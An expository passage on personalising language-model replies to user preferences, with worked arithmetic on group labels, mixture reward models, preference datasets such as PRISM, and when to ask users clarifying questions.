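Developers can condition a model on the user by giving it information about the person it is writing for, but a group label may not help much. Suppose half of users are under 40, and 80 percent of them want brief replies, while only 40 percent of older users do. Giving everyone brief replies satisfies 60 percent of users. Writing briefly for younger users and at length for older ones raises that to 70 percent. If the shares are 70 and 50 percent, knowing a user's age doesn't help, because brief replies suit at least half of each group.

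Santurkar and colleagues told models to answer as members of 22 groups. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to the group's, but they still matched some groups better than others. The doubled differences in Grief-Albert and colleagues' interviews suggest that a post-trained model may also caricature a group. Training on real survey data can help. In *AlignSurvey* (2025), models trained this way predicted the attitudes of elderly, rural and low-income people more accurately than GPT-4o and Claude did, though predicting someone's attitudes is different from writing a reply they will like.

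A person's own choices can reveal more about their preferences than a label can. Developers can replace the single reward with a mixture, which assumes several kinds of user, each with their own reward. Suppose that 60 percent of users favour brief replies, 40 percent favour long ones, and everyone picks their favoured length 95 percent of the time. Brief replies then win 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 59 percent, of comparisons. After a new user chooses a brief reply once, a single reward model still predicts a 59 percent chance that they will choose brief again. The mixture gives a 97 percent probability that the user favours brief replies, and so predicts a 92 percent chance.

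Fitting such a mixture requires repeated choices by the same people. The median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues have since released a larger dataset, Community Alignment, in which the median participant made 67. At least ten people judged replies to each of 2,582 prompts in that dataset, which makes it easier to distinguish real disagreement from occasional mistakes.

A mixture doesn't determine what to write for someone the model knows nothing about. Always writing briefly satisfies 60 percent of such users, while choosing each length half the time gives everyone an equal chance of getting the length they prefer but satisfies only 50 percent. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to a minority's preferences when a text particularly affects that minority. This is a judgment about fairness that can't be derived from preference data.

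The model could instead reply with a question about the length the user wants. If 60 percent of users want brief replies and a reply of the wrong length causes 1 unit of annoyance, replying briefly to everyone causes 0.4 units on average, so a question is worthwhile if it causes less annoyance than that. If 95 percent of users wanted brief replies, the question would have to cause less than 0.05 units. Ratings of single replies tend to discourage questions, as Meta found, but some people miss them. One PRISM participant complained that a conversation "was missing asking me questions".

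Asking users about the request at hand is probably more useful than asking about their general values. In PRISM, what people said beforehand was important to them was only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing a reply. Asking users also doesn't resolve conflicts between what they want and what others want. For example, Ouyang and colleagues point out that a company building on OpenAI's models may want to keep people on its platform as long as possible, which its users may not want.
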